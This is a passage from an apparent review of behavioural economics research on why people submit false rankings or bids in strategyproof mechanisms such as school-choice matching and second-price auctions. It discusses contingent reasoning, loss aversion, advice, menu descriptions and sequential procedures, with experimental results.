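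They reworded the other four problems in the same way. One was a simpler version of the voting task. Another was Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on "yellow or blue" than on "red or blue", but would rather bet on red than on yellow. Blue makes no difference to either choice, so the two preferences conflict. The last two came from Maurice Allais. In one, people choose between $4 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $5.30, and then choose again when there is an 85 percent chance that both options will pay nothing. In the other, they choose between hypothetical prizes of $100 million and $500 million, and the experimenters change an amount that both options pay.

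| Problem | Mistaken or inconsistent, standard form | Mistaken or inconsistent, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 84.8% | 46.0% |
| Second-price auction | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Ellsberg's balls | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, small prizes | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Allais, hypothetical millions | 19.1% | 28.6% |

The rise in the last row could be due to chance. In the other four problems, rewording removed about half of the errors. Much of the pattern in Ellsberg's puzzle disappeared when people had to think about the case that mattered, although economists usually explain that pattern as a dislike of unknown odds. As with Cason and Plott's $2 card, a mistake can look like an unusual preference.

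Esponda and Vespa also gave 131 people both the standard and reworded forms of every problem. Of those who overbid in the standard auction, 80 percent did not overbid in the reworded one, and almost nobody overbid only in the reworded one. These participants saw all the standard problems first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. When another group saw the reworded problems first, some of the differences between the two forms were smaller.

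In the new wording, people read that the choice mattered only in some cases and were asked to choose as if one of those cases had arisen. Esponda and Vespa tried the first part without the second in the voting and Ellsberg problems, and found no significant improvement. The hints in the earlier voting experiment had also failed. People can know when their choice matters and still not ask themselves what they would want in that situation.

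The simpler voting task also raises a problem for Li's theory. The jar held seven white balls and three black ones. If the ball drawn was white, both computers voted White, and if it was black, they split. Voting Black therefore won the $5 prize for certain, which makes it obviously dominant, yet 85 percent of participants voted White. In *Cognitive Limitations*, Niederle and Vespa (2023) suspect that obviousness helps mainly when the procedure itself puts people in the situation that matters, as a rising clock does.

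### How far this explains misreporting

Niederle and Vespa suggest attributing a person's errors to difficulty with contingent reasoning if she chooses well when the presentation directs her to the relevant cases and badly when it doesn't. By that test, this difficulty accounts for a little under half of the errors in the simpler voting task. The 46 percent who still voted badly after the rewording must have had some other difficulty.

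Their main example from education is an experiment by Alex Rees-Jones, Ran Shorrer and Chloe Tergiman, in which participants could apply to two of three colleges. College A paid $10 and admitted anyone with a test score of at least 50. B paid $5 and required 45, and C paid $2.50 and took everyone. Each participant had a single score, drawn at random from 0 to 99.

About half applied to A and B. But B matters only if A rejects the applicant, and B accepts just five of the 50 scores that A rejects. Applying to A and B therefore carries a 45 percent chance of getting nothing, a risk that applying to A and C avoids. When participants saw the same two gambles without the colleges, they preferred the one that came from applying to A and C.

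Perhaps they never asked themselves what would happen if A turned them down. They may also have believed that the two colleges' decisions were unrelated. Niederle and Vespa point out that a college system could address the first problem by asking applicants to imagine that their first choice has rejected them, but the second would call for reminding them that both colleges use the same score. The two-college limit means that this procedure is not strategyproof, so the experiment shows people choosing a poor fallback rather than ranking schools in a false order when honesty is safe.

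The auction experiment is more closely linked to misreporting, because the second-price auction is strategyproof and the rewording stopped most of the overbidding. However, bidders faced only one rival, with three possible bids. In deferred acceptance, an applicant would have to imagine which schools might reject her and whom her own application might displace. Niederle and Vespa say we can only speculate about how much contingent reasoning matters in more complex settings. They expect it to matter most where the calculations are easy and people choose well with help. Rees-Jones and Shorrer list contingent reasoning among at least eight possible explanations for misreporting in school matches, including overconfidence and preferences that applicants have not fully formed. They say researchers have not settled on any of them.

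The error rates in these tasks would not predict those in a school match, even if the same weakness affected both. In the voting task, someone who doesn't think about ties will probably vote for the more common colour, which is often wrong. In a strategyproof match, the same person may be honest by default, as many of Guillen and Veszteg's participants seem to have been. Poor contingent reasoning may therefore lead to a misreport only when something else, such as a rumour or a low test score, prompts one.

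A direct test would give the same people a contingent reasoning task and a school-ranking task with assigned preferences. Researchers could identify the people who solve the reasoning task only when someone directs them to the relevant case, and then see whether similar help with the ranking task makes those people in particular more honest. This would be more informative than a correlation between the two kinds of error, which could arise simply because careless or tired participants do badly at both tasks.

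## Rival explanations for avoiding long shots

In the most common misreport, an applicant moves a desirable option down her list, or leaves it off, because she doubts she will get it. Hungarian applicants did this more often after the government cut funding, and medical students did it more often when a computer gave them low scores. Poor contingent reasoning could stop people from seeing that honesty is safe, but it doesn't explain why they avoid long shots in particular. Economists have proposed several explanations that do.

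Suppose an applicant values one school at 10 and another at 6. The second school will certainly take her, and the first will take her with probability p. Under a strategyproof rule, ranking the better school first gets her 10 with probability p and 6 otherwise, an average of 6 + 4p. Ranking the safe school first gets her 6, so honesty is better unless p is zero. Each explanation changes this calculation in a different way.

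### Disappointment and pride

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, suggest that applicants compare the place they get with the one they expected. An applicant who ranks the better school first has some hope of getting in, so being placed at the safe school feels like a loss.

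In the simplest version of this theory, honest ranking is worth

6 + 4p − 4Lp(1 − p),

where L is the extra weight she gives to losses over gains. The last term is the cost of uncertainty, which is greatest when p is one half. With L = 2 and p = 0.1, honesty is worth only 5.68, so she puts the safe school first and avoids the disappointment. At p = 0.6 honesty is worth 6.48, so she ranks the schools honestly. She switches at p = 0.5. If L is 1 or less, she is always honest.

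In *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022) worked out which false lists this version can explain. In this version, an applicant who puts her true favourite first also ranks the other schools honestly. If she puts another school first, she lists the schools she prefers to it in reverse order and the ones she likes less in their true order. With four schools, only 8 of the 24 possible lists fit this pattern, including the honest one. Loss aversion therefore can't explain why someone would keep her favourite first but swap her second and third choices.

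In this version, the gap in value between the two schools doesn't affect which one she ranks first, because it multiplies both the benefit and the drawback of honesty. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin instead value each school separately, since each offers a different life, with its own friends, city and career. An applicant who expects to attend the safe school grows attached to it, and giving it up hurts even if she gets into the better one. With the same loss aversion as before, their formula has her rank the safe school first whenever her chance at the better one is below 75 percent. The gap now matters too, and at even odds she would be honest only if the better school were worth more than three times as much as the safe one. Very loss-averse people may leave schools off their lists.

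Meisner, in *Report-dependent utility and strategy-proofness*, proposes the simpler motive that people like getting what they put first and dislike being turned down. Suppose the applicant gets a bonus of 1 if the school she listed first admits her. Ranking the safe school first is then worth 7, and ranking honestly is worth 6 + 5p, where p is her chance at the better school, so she ranks the safe school first if p is below 20 percent. An applicant with no chance at the better school would do so for any bonus, however small.

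The bonus might come from pride, or from having a good story to tell. Rees-Jones and Shorrer mention that American medical students are regularly advised to call their match their first choice, whether or not it was. The bonus can also be financial. Meisner notes that some private universities in Turkey charge lower tuition to students who rank them near the top.

### Pessimism, habit and neglect of later options

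Even a small burden in listing a school, such as the time it takes to research it, may deter an applicant who thinks she has little chance of getting in. If listing the better school lowers her payoff by 0.2, she omits it when she puts her chance below 5 percent. Such burdens explain omitted schools better than reversed rankings, since moving a school down the list saves no effort.

Some applicants do give up on schools that would have taken them. Meisner reports that in Mexico City, 23 percent of the students who did not rank their favourite school first would have got in if they had. But surveys more often find optimism. Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe research in which Mexico City students tended to overestimate their exam scores, and applicants in Chile underestimated their risk of ending up with no place. Still, someone who is generally optimistic may underestimate their chances at a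 particular school.

Applicants may also avoid long shots out of habit. In job markets and in dating, other options may disappear while you pursue a long shot, and immediate acceptance works similarly. An applicant who is used to such systems may assume that the safe school will be full by the time anyone considers her second choice. She then ranks the better school first only if 10p is greater than 6, meaning her chance there is above 60 percent.

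Rees-Jones and Shorrer knew of no study whose main aim was to test this explanation, probably because it is hard to separate from the others. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin object that believing a higher rank improves the chance of admission can't explain why people leave funded places off their lists. Where admission depends on a cut-off score, the applicant would also have to believe that ranking a programme higher lowers its cut-off. These objections are stronger against a mistaken belief than against a habit, since people can follow a rule of thumb without working out what it implies.

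Finally, applicants may undervalue what happens after a rejection. Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe a study of college admissions in Ningxia, China, in which Wang and colleagues suggest that some students judge each school as if a rejection there would leave them with nothing. Such a student also compares 10p with 6, even if she knows that the safe school will hold her place.

The Ningxia system used deferred acceptance with limited lists. The most common kind of first choice was a college nearly certain to admit the student, and most students ranked some less selective college above a more selective one. Either choice could reflect a student's real tastes, but further analysis and a survey experiment suggested that mistakes played a part. Wang and colleagues estimated that their theory described about half of the students better than full rationality did.

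| Explanation | Assumption in the example | The applicant avoids the better school if her chance there is below | A prediction that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, simplest version | L = 2 | 50% | If her true favourite is first, the rest of her list is honest |
| Caring about rank | Bonus of 1 for getting the school listed first | 20% | She puts her likely school first even when her list can't change the result |
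| Pessimism and listing costs | Listing costs 0.2 | 5%, in her own estimate | She omits schools more often than she reverses them |
| Carried-over habit | She thinks the safe school fills up unless she ranks it first | 60% | She hedges less once she understands that a safe school will wait |
| Neglect of later options | She treats a rejection as leaving her with nothing | 60% | She hedges less when someone points out her next option |

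### Several explanations for the same lists

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin tested loss aversion on data from Li's experiment on obvious strategyproofness. In each of ten rounds, four participants ranked four cash prizes worth between zero and $1.25. Before ranking, each participant saw a private score from 1 to 10, which strongly indicated how early her turn would come. Serial dictatorship then determined who got which prize. Of the lists submitted, 29 percent were not in order of value.

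People misreported more often when their scores gave them worse odds. At most 91 percent of lists were honest among people with the three highest scores, 79 percent among those with the middle four, and 61 percent among those with the lowest three. The smallest prize was on top in no more than 3 percent of lists in the highest-scoring group and in as many as 21 percent in the lowest-scoring group.

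The researchers estimated that participants weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. They compared this loss-aversion model with one in which people are not loss averse but make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when a mistake would cost more. The observed choices were more than ten million times more likely under the loss-aversion model. Li had also run a one-round version with stakes 12 times higher, and the estimate was similar, with losses weighed 2.2 times as heavily as gains.

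This is strong evidence against that alternative, but it doesn't show that most of the misreports were deliberate. Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?* that loss aversion alone would lead to a false list in this setting only if losses weighed more than three times as heavily as gains. The average estimate is well below that, but individual estimates varied a good deal, so some participants may have been loss averse enough. For the others, the model can explain false lists only as random mistakes, which loss aversion makes less harmful and therefore more common.

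Other explanations also fit the data. The most common false list swapped the two largest prizes, and some participants reversed the whole order. Meisner shows that people who care about how high they ranked the prize they receive could do both. Someone with a low score would aim lower if she neglected later options or thought the mechanism was immediate acceptance. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin report evidence against the second possibility.

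In another version of Li's experiment, participants took turns choosing from the remaining prizes, and most of the mistakes disappeared. Li's theory predicts this because taking turns removes the need for contingent reasoning. Loss aversion also predicts it, because a participant knows on her turn which prizes she can have and doesn't risk hoping for one she won't get. Caring about rank predicts it as well, because she can truthfully say that she got what she picked.

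Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022), in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, tested loss aversion with new experiments. They assigned 500 participants to one of four versions of deferred acceptance, each with the same ten school-choice problems. Participants misreported more when competition was stronger, and their most common misreports were the ones the theory predicted. They misreported least in a version where offers reached them step by step, also as predicted. But participants misreported far more overall than loss aversion could explain, and the researchers called the theory incomplete.

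Meisner suggests ways to distinguish loss aversion from caring about rank. If an applicant knows that she will end up at a particular school whatever she lists, caring about rank gives her a reason to put that school first, but loss aversion doesn't, because she has no uncertain hopes to lower. If all schools are equally hard to get into, loss aversion may still lead her to demote her favourite, but caring about rank won't, because no other school offers a better chance of getting her first choice.

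The size of the gap between options is a less useful test. Meisner cites an experiment by Klijn and colleagues in which people with weaker preferences misreported more. This result counts against the simplest version of loss aversion, in which the gap has no effect, but not against the version with separate lives. We would also expect it if people are more careful when mistakes matter more.

### Measuring the feelings more directly

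Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, used real goods to test whether people care how highly they ranked the object they receive. Participants first stated how much 20 objects were worth to them. They then ranked five of these: a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a pack of pens. Some received an object through serial dictatorship and others through immediate acceptance. Afterwards, everyone stated again how much the object they had received was worth to them.

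Under serial dictatorship, people who got their first choice valued it on average $2.87 more than before, while people who got their last choice valued it $0.69 less. Under immediate acceptance, people who got their first choice valued it only about $0.60 more, and the average change did not clearly decline with rank. A relationship between rank and the change in value did appear in a statistical analysis that accounted for other factors, including participants' attitudes to risk. Kloosterman and Troyan call their results mixed.

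The stronger result may have a simpler explanation. Someone who undervalued the backpack at first, then looked again and liked it, would both rank it higher and later value it more. Rank and value would then be linked even if rank had no effect on value. The link would be weaker under immediate acceptance, where people also rank objects for strategic reasons. Even if getting a first choice does make people value an object more, they may not anticipate this when they write their lists.

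Only about 40 percent of participants ranked the objects in line with their first valuations, and the rate was no higher under serial dictatorship than under immediate acceptance. This could be because participants cared about rank, or because the experiment used real objects and so gave them no payment table to copy.

Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which participants had no rivals, priorities or chains of rejections to think about. The 421 participants were mostly students at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. Each ranked two imaginary employers, one paying €10 and the other €4, and was certain to get a job at one of them. The instructions gave the exact chance that only the €10 job, only the €4 job or both would be open.

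| | Balanced odds | Unfavourable odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the €10 job is open | 40% | 5% |
| Only the €4 job is open | 50% | 85% |
| Both are open | 10% | 10% |
| Value of L above which loss aversion favours a false list | 10 | 1.25 |
| Participants who ranked the €4 job first | 3.8% | 7.5% |

A participant's list mattered only if both jobs were open, which happened 10 percent of the time in both groups. Almost nobody is loss averse enough to misreport when the odds are balanced, but even moderate loss aversion should be enough when the odds are unfavourable. The misreporting rate was only 3.7 percentage points higher under the unfavourable odds (95 percent confidence interval: −0.7 to 8.2), and the difference could be due to chance. In comparable experiments with full matching procedures, between 14 and 75 percent of participants misreport.

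The result also counts against two of the other explanations. Under the unfavourable odds, ranking the €4 job first raised the chance of getting a first choice from 15 to 95 percent, at an average cost of 60 cents. Anyone who valued getting a first choice at more than 75 cents should have ranked that job first. Anyone who ignored what would happen after a rejection should have done the same, since a 95 percent chance of €4 is worth more than a 15 percent chance of €10. However, participants took a quiz before ranking the jobs and learned that they could not end up without a job, which may have prevented this error.

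Chen and colleagues argue that the difference they found is close to the most that disappointment could contribute in any matching procedure. Their argument depends on people being as loss averse about a school as about €6. Parents may dread rejection from a school they have hoped for all year more than participants dread earning less from a six-minute task. Because the list rarely mattered, some participants may have put the larger sum first without thinking, which would hide any effect of the odds. Still, more than 92 percent were honest even under the unfavourable odds, so most misreports in ordinary laboratory experiments probably come from something this design removed. Misunderstanding of the rules is the obvious candidate, but the design removed other things too.

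Prompting medical students to think about where they expected to match had no detectable effect either, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek also report a more suggestive result. Among students who expected to get the first choice on their real residency list, 75.1 percent were honest in the experiment, compared with 80.1 percent of the others. Rees-Jones and Skowronek think some students believe they should put an attainable programme first, and follow this rule in both the real match and the experiment. But students who wanted to avoid disappointment would do the same.

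Meisner mentions a case that is particularly hard to explain by loss aversion. Applicants to German medical programmes had to submit three lists at once, to three separate procedures, and some deliberately submitted lists that contradicted each other, which left the outcome partly to chance. Loss-averse people should dislike the extra uncertainty. Meisner suggests that these applicants may have wanted to feel less responsible for the result, or to be able to say afterwards that it matched one of their lists.

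### When a false list is not a mistake

An applicant who follows an old habit or forgets about her next option would want to change her list if she understood the procedure better. One who is too pessimistic about her chances might change hers after seeing accurate admission figures. But an applicant who understands the rules and is protecting herself from disappointment has neither reason to change her list. A ranking form lets her state which school she prefers, but not how much she would mind being turned down. Rees-Jones and Shorrer therefore suggest that "misrepresentation" may be the wrong word for what she does.

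Telling applicants that rejections are common could have different effects even among people who are protecting their feelings. It might soften disappointment for those who are loss averse. Meisner points out that it might also make people prouder of not being rejected, which would give those who care about rank more reason to avoid long shots.

Which explanation is right also affects the choice of procedure. Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Kloosterman and Troyan that parents don't like getting a school they ranked low. Economists usually dismiss the high share of first choices under immediate acceptance, because families have adjusted their lists to get it. But if parents value getting the school they listed first for its own sake, that high share is partly a real benefit. Kloosterman and Troyan prove that, under certain simplifying assumptions, immediate acceptance can then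 leave people better off overall than serial dictatorship. In their experiment, the two procedures did equally well.

Self-protection can also change who gets into elite schools, a kind of unfairness that strategyproof rules were supposed to prevent. In Meisner and von Wangenheim's model, strong students who fear disappointment don't apply to these schools, and weaker students who are bolder or more confident take the seats.

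Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin leave open whether choices driven by loss aversion are mistakes of another kind. An applicant might give up years at a better school to avoid a disappointment that would fade in a week. School officials can truthfully tell her that a false list will never get her a better place, but whether an honest list is better for her overall also depends on how much the disappointment should count.

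## Trials that change what participants are told

The easiest remedy to try for misreporting is a better explanation, because the organiser has to change only the advice or the instructions, not the procedure or the form. Economists have tested several kinds of explanation, a few of which made people less honest.

### Advice from strangers and from organisers

Families often learn about a school match from each other. *Lying through Their Teeth* (Guillen and Hing, 2013) reports that an official video about New Orleans's new system had only 100 views by the end of the first admissions round. In Boston, five years after the city voted for deferred acceptance, one mother wrote on her blog that she loved a certain school but would probably list it fourth. She believed a family almost had to put it first to have a chance.

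Guillen and Hing tested how much such talk affects people by having 109 students at the University of Sydney rank four schools under top trading cycles, each against three computer players. Participants earned $20, $15, $10 or $5 depending on which school they got, and the $15 school was their local one. Some participants also saw advice on the screen. The correct advice was that the procedure rewards truthful reporting, so participants should rank the schools by their true value. The wrong advice was to "be realistic" about popular schools and to put the local school first if it was quite good. Guillen and Hing introduced the advice as the kind of thing people find "in a newspaper or by word of mouth" and told participants that it was not an instruction.

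| Advice | Participants | Ranked all four schools honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 73% |
| Correct | 28 | 50% |
| Wrong | 29 | 28% |
| Both | 26 | 42% |

The wrong advice clearly did harm. The evidence that the correct advice did harm is much weaker, because the groups were small and the gap between 73 and 50 percent could be due to chance. But there is no sign that the correct advice helped. Guillen and Hing suggest that it may have made some participants suspicious, because copying the schools in order of payment seemed too simple to be worth an experiment.

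Someone who understood why honesty was safe could have ignored all this advice. Most participants had correctly worked out an example of the procedure beforehand, but they were no more likely to be honest than the rest. When Guillen and Hing asked afterwards whether participants would reconsider their lists if they could play again, all nine honest participants who had ended up at the $5 school said yes.

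Advice worked better in an auction experiment. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied a version of the second-price auction that sells several items at once. Only 20 percent of bids were honest without advice, compared with 47 percent with advice about strategyproofness. Honesty without advice was much less common than among the Sydney students, most of whom were already honest by default, so advice could raise the rate further.

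*The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms* (Guillen and Hakimov, 2018) tested advice in a real choice. The researchers asked first-year economics students which of three topics they would most like to write an essay on, and most students named the same one. They then used the top trading cycles procedure to divide the students evenly among the topics. One group read a description of the procedure, another read only that honest reporting was best, and a third read both.

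Comparing the third group with each of the others separates the two effects. Telling students that honesty was best made them more honest, and describing the procedure made them less so. The second result is less certain, because Guillen and Hakimov called both effects significant in an earlier working paper, *How to get truthful reporting in matching markets* (2015), but only the first in their summary of the 2018 article. If describing the procedure did reduce honesty, a likely reason is that the details gave students something to strategise about.

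A plain statement may have worked in the classroom but not in the Sydney laboratory because in the classroom it came from the people running the allocation, while in Sydney it was not attributed to anyone and carried a disclaimer. The two settings also differed in many other ways. The effect of an organiser's advice still depends on whether applicants believe the organiser.

### Showing applicants their menu

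Organisers often rely on authority to persuade applicants to be honest. The American residency match used to introduce a video about its algorithm by mentioning that research on it had led to a Nobel Prize, and then told applicants to list their true preferences. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) looked for descriptions that would let applicants see for themselves why honesty is their best strategy.

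They call their solution a menu description. It has two steps:

1. Use everyone else's reports to find the set of schools open to Ann, which is her menu.
2. Give Ann the school on her menu that she ranked highest.

One sentence is then enough to show that honesty is safe, as with serial dictatorship: Ann's list can't change her menu, and an honest list gets her the school she likes best on that menu. The menu is hard to see in the usual description of deferred acceptance, because Ann's applications and everyone else's set off rejections in the same process.

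The organiser can find Ann's menu by running the whole procedure again for each school, with Ann listing only that school, and checking whether she gets in. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a more direct method. The organiser leaves Ann out and runs deferred acceptance in reverse, so that schools make offers to students, starting with those who have the highest priority. Each student holds the best offer she has received so far. When the offers stop, Ann's menu consists of every school that has an empty seat or ranks her above the student it ended up with.

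In the original example, Ann and Ben prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while Cal prefers Y to X and X to Z. X's priority order is Cal, Ben, Ann, and Y's is Ann, Cal, Ben. With Ann left out, the process runs like this:

1. X and Y both make an offer to Cal. He holds Y's and turns X down.
2. X makes an offer to Ben, who holds it because X is his favourite.
3. Z makes offers too, but both students prefer what they have, so its seat stays empty.

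Ben has priority over Ann at X, so X is not on her menu. Ann has priority over Cal at Y, so Y is on her menu, and so is Z. This menu is the same whatever ranking she submits. If she is honest she gets Y, as she did under the usual procedure. With the other priority order at X (Ann, Ben, Cal), the same steps still place Ben at X and Cal at Y. But Ann now has priority over Ben at X, so all three schools are on her menu, and she gets X if she is honest.

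The placements in this calculation are hypothetical. In the original example, Ben holds X while Ann is out of the market, but he ends up at Z once she takes part. An official would have to explain this carefully, or parents might think Ben was guaranteed the seat at X.

The reversal is necessary. Suppose there are two schools, each with one seat. Ben prefers X and Cal prefers Y, but X's priority order is Cal, Ann, Ben and Y's is Ben, Ann, Cal. If Ben and Cal applied to the schools, Ben would get X and Cal would get Y. Each school ranks Ann above the student it holds, so both would seem open to her. But if she applied to X, she would displace Ben, who would displace Cal at Y, who would then displace her at X. When the schools make the offers, X gets Cal and Y gets Ben, each school's highest-priority student, so Ann's menu is correctly empty.

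Top trading cycles needs a much smaller change. The order in which the organiser clears the loops doesn't affect the result, so he can first clear every loop that doesn't include Ann. The schools that remain are her menu. She gets whichever of them she points to, because pointing to it completes a loop. In the original example no loop can form without Ann, so she can choose from all three schools and gets X.

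Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that the usual description of deferred acceptance has no such simple adjustment. Someone following that description goes down each applicant's list from the top and keeps track of a single tentative assignment. If they still went down the lists this way, but had to work out Ann's menu before using her list and then work out everyone's placement, they would have to keep track of an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of applicants. That is nearly as much as memorising every list.

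Menu descriptions also make it harder to see that a school won't admit more students than it has seats, which the usual description makes obvious. Each family has its own calculation, and Ann's doesn't show that she and Ben haven't been given the same seat, so some families might trust the system less.

### Testing five descriptions

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested the menu description of deferred acceptance in a laboratory experiment with 542 people. Each participant received one of five descriptions. Two explained how to calculate the result, one by the traditional procedure and the other by the menu method. Two more left out the calculation and conveyed only that the procedure was strategyproof. One of these resembled a textbook definition, and the other was a short menu statement that other people's reports determine which options are open to you and that you get whichever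 of those you ranked highest. The fifth gave almost no information. The researchers then used specially designed tests to measure how well participants understood that honesty was safe.

| Description | Understanding of strategyproofness |
|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% |
| Traditional procedure | 56% |
| Full menu procedure | 58% |
| Textbook statement | 62% |
| Short menu statement | 71% |

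Participants learned the traditional procedure well, and 76 percent mastered it at the first attempt. But they scored only two percentage points higher on understanding strategyproofness than people who had learned almost nothing. Parents who learn the algorithm step by step from their district may therefore still be unsure whether to be honest.

The full menu procedure did little better, although the argument for honesty follows from it in one sentence. It was harder to learn than the traditional procedure, and participants working out hypothetical offers may not have noticed that their own list did not affect those offers. The short statement removes that distraction. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that an organiser who wants to explain the calculation could add the short statement as a summary.

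The short menu statement also did better than the textbook one. Understanding a textbook definition takes some contingent reasoning, whereas choosing from a menu is familiar, and diners don't order their second-favourite dish in the hope of improving what the kitchen has.

Better understanding had little effect on average behaviour. The share of honest play ranged only from 48 to 59 percent across the five groups. It jumped to very high rates among people who scored above roughly 75 to 80 percent on the tests, rather than rising steadily with understanding. Even the group with the short menu statement averaged only 71 percent on the tests, which may be why it did not produce many more honest lists. If so, partial understanding has very little effect, and a modest further improvement could change behaviour a good deal.

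But the researchers randomly assigned descriptions, not levels of understanding. People who score highly on such tests may be more careful or better at reasoning, and might have been honest under any description. The jump therefore doesn't prove that raising other people's scores to the same level would make them equally honest.

### Where menu descriptions help

Results from other procedures are mixed. In an earlier experiment, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas used menu descriptions for a second-price auction with five bidders and for median voting, in which everyone names a number and the middle one becomes the result. The menu description made people more honest in the vote but made no difference in the auction.

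In the auction, the menu is especially simple because the bidder can either buy at the highest rival bid or not buy at all. Zhang argues that describing this menu leaves the bidder with much the same task as before, since she still has to write down a number without knowing the price and gets no help comparing possible bids. Zhang acknowledges that an experiment can fail to find an effect for other reasons. This explanation also doesn't show why the description helped in median voting, where people write down a single number too.

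Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025), in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, had more success with top trading cycles. They told participants that each person is guaranteed the best available position according to her own list, and that what is available depends only on other people's reports. More participants were then honest. They reran the procedure for each option to determine what was available, and they added a short summary. The summary may have mattered most, since the short statement also did best in the test of deferred acceptance. People also tend to find top trading cycles more confusing than deferred acceptance, so an explanation that avoids its mechanics may help more.

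The new description helped numerate participants more than others. That is a drawback for a school district that adopted a strategyproof rule to protect families who are bad at strategy. Gonczarowski and colleagues observe that unequal understanding can preserve some of the disparities such rules are meant to remove. A description that makes families more honest on average could even widen the gap between those who understand it and those who don't.

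### Understanding, obedience and behaviour

These trials measure success in different ways. Guillen and Hakimov counted honest rankings, which is enough if a district only wants to learn which schools families prefer. But that count doesn't show whether people would stay honest if they were given bad advice. In Sydney, 73 percent of participants were honest without advice, and two sentences of bad advice lowered the rate to 28 percent. An applicant who is honest because an official told her to be may be just as easy to sway. When the Sydney students saw the right and wrong advice side by side, most misreported. Parents face a similar conflict when the district and their neighbours give them different advice.

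Understanding ought to protect people better, since someone who knows that her list can't change her menu has a reason to reject the neighbours' advice. These trials don't test that, because no participant received both the menu statement and the bad advice. An organiser can print "rank your true preferences" on every form, but a menu statement takes thought to understand, and the people who most need it may not give it any. Some applicants who understand the rule may still put a safe school first to avoid disappointment.

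Rees-Jones and Shorrer think a major advantage of strategyproof rules is that organisers can give simple, trustworthy advice, which they consider valuable even when some people ignore it. The trials support giving such advice prominently. They give less support to the common practice of explaining the algorithm in detail and leaving applicants to work out that honesty is their best strategy, although organisers may have other good reasons to publish the details, such as letting outsiders check the system.

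### Explaining the incentives, and naming the lie

As in the classroom trial, more explanation seems to have backfired in an experiment on reporting beliefs. Economists often ask participants how likely they think an event is, and pay them by a formula designed to make the honest answer the most profitable. Gonczarowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which explaining these incentives increased false reports. A person who would have given her honest estimate may start to look for a better answer once she sees a payment formula. She is reporting a belief rather than a preference, as she would in a school ranking, but in both cases participants can take the organiser's proof that honesty is best as a reason to calculate.

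Another approach keeps the incentives the same but changes what a false report is called. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested this with 159 people at Texas A&M University. In each round, two workers reported whether they were beginners or experts, and a rule used the reports to set their tasks and salaries. A third participant, the "staffer", made no decisions but earned $5 if the reports identified both workers correctly, $3 if only one and $1 if neither.

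The rule was strategyproof, but a beginner still had a reason to lie, because doing so raised her colleague's pay. Her own pay depended only on what her colleague reported. She earned $2 if her colleague reported being a beginner and $4 if her colleague reported being an expert. If she falsely claimed to be an expert, an honest colleague earned $2 more and the staffer earned $2 less. Two beginners who both lied would earn $4 each instead of $2.

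Some workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B" and typed the label of their choice. Others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The consequences were identical, but only the second group had to state a falsehood to misreport. Brown and colleagues found that the explicit wording led more workers to report honestly, which raised their earnings.

The researchers also changed the incentives by letting workers decline to answer. If one worker declined, the rule treated her as the opposite of whatever her colleague reported. A beginner who claimed to be an expert would then earn $2 instead of $4 if her colleague declined, so lying now carried a small risk. This change had less effect than the wording did.

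The wording gave these workers no new information about their interests. It worked because people strongly dislike lying. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 90 papers on experiments in which people could lie for money without getting caught, for example by misreporting a private die roll. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

A school district could use this idea by asking parents to confirm that their list shows their true order of preference. The effect might be smaller, though, because the workers knew which answer was true and could see that a lie took money from someone else. A mother who puts first a school her child is likely to get into usually thinks she is being realistic, and she may not feel that she is lying.

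## Trials that change how participants are asked

Even with a better explanation, participants still have to submit a complete list or a single bid. A sequential procedure instead asks them for one choice at a time, which in some cases makes honesty obviously dominant without changing who should get what. Li tested whether people then make fewer mistakes.

### Clocks and turns

Li ran the experiment at Ohio State University in 2015 with 144 students, who stayed in the same groups of four throughout. Half the groups bid in ten sealed second-price auctions and the other half in ten clock auctions, where bidders could see how many rivals remained. The prize was worth between $10 and $130 to each bidder, and the instructions gave no advice on how to bid.

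If everyone is honest, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. In the first five rounds, the two differed by an average of $8.04 in the sealed auctions and $3.19 in the clock auctions. In the last five rounds, they differed by $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large relative to the roughly $4 that an honest winner could expect to gain.

The students may have been more familiar with rising prices than with sealed bids. To check this, Li added ten rounds with an unusual rule. To win, the highest bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by more than a random surcharge of up to $3, and then paid the second-highest bid plus the surcharge. Bidders learned the surcharge only afterwards. Honesty was still the dominant strategy, and in the last five rounds the average error was $3.69 with sealed bids and $1.29 with a clock. This doesn't completely rule out familiarity, because each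 group kept the format it had already practised.

The contrast was just as strong in Li's serial dictatorship games, where 64 percent of games ended with the honest outcome when participants submitted ranked lists and 93 percent did when they took turns choosing. Comparing outcomes is fair because it ignores false lists that didn't affect the result.

The one-round version had 404 new participants and prizes of up to $15. Sixty percent of the list games and 92 percent of the turn-taking games ended with the honest outcome. People who submitted a false list lost $2.30 on average.

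### What the clock adds

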